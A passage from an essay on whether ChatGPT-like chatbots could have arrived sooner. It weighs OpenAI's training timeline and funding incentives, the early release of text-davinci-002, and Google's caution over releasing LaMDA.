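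The tuning could have happened at the same time. OpenAI had a working method for training on human feedback by September 2020, and it could have paid people to chat with a model, as Anthropic later did. A ChatGPT-like system could therefore have been built between early 2021 and early 2022. The later date allows for slow chip deliveries and for time to learn how to add code to the training text, which OpenAI worked out with Codex in 2021.

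However, an investor who looked at GPT-3's income in late 2020 would have had little reason to pay for a model eight times as expensive. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman recalls that most of the world ignored the GPT-3 API, and that the only real businesses built on it were a few that sold copywriting. If OpenAI or Microsoft had paid for one anyway, ChatGPT might have come more than a year sooner.

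### The same models, released sooner

Releasing GPT-3.5 earlier would have gained at most eight months. The first tuned version, text-davinci-002, reached OpenAI's customers in March 2022, without the training on human feedback or conversations that ChatGPT received. OpenAI could have built a chat page for it within weeks, but some users might not have come back after trying it. Anthropic had also trained its first Claude by that spring but chose to delay its release.

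Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, told Ars Technica in 2024 that GPT-3 or even GPT-3.5 could probably have existed in 2019 or 2020. This is easy to accept for GPT-3, because OpenAI may have finished it in 2019, and by January 2020 Google had used up to half as much compute on its chatbot Meena as OpenAI used on GPT-3. It is much harder to accept for GPT-3.5, because no company is known to have had such a model then. Building one would have required either hindsight or much more money, so a company could not have had one just by releasing its work earlier.

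Google's best candidate for an early release was LaMDA, which it showed in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reports that Google invited several authors to try Wordcraft, an experimental writing tool based on LaMDA, and that some of them found it useful for research. But Google was still worried about LaMDA's mistakes.

Google hesitated over a chatbot, but not over every use of the transformer. Polosukhin, another of the inventors, told NBC Chicago that Google began using transformers in Google Translate in 2018 and that they made it massively better. Translate's users were already used to imperfect translations, so a better model could only reduce complaints, whereas a chatbot would have been a new product with new mistakes.

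How much Google lost by waiting depends on how good a chatbot had to be for the public to keep using it. Meta's BlenderBot 3 never caught on, and LaMDA might not have either if Google had released it in May 2021. If it had caught on, the chatbot boom would have started a year and a half sooner, but with a model that had trouble with simple subtraction.
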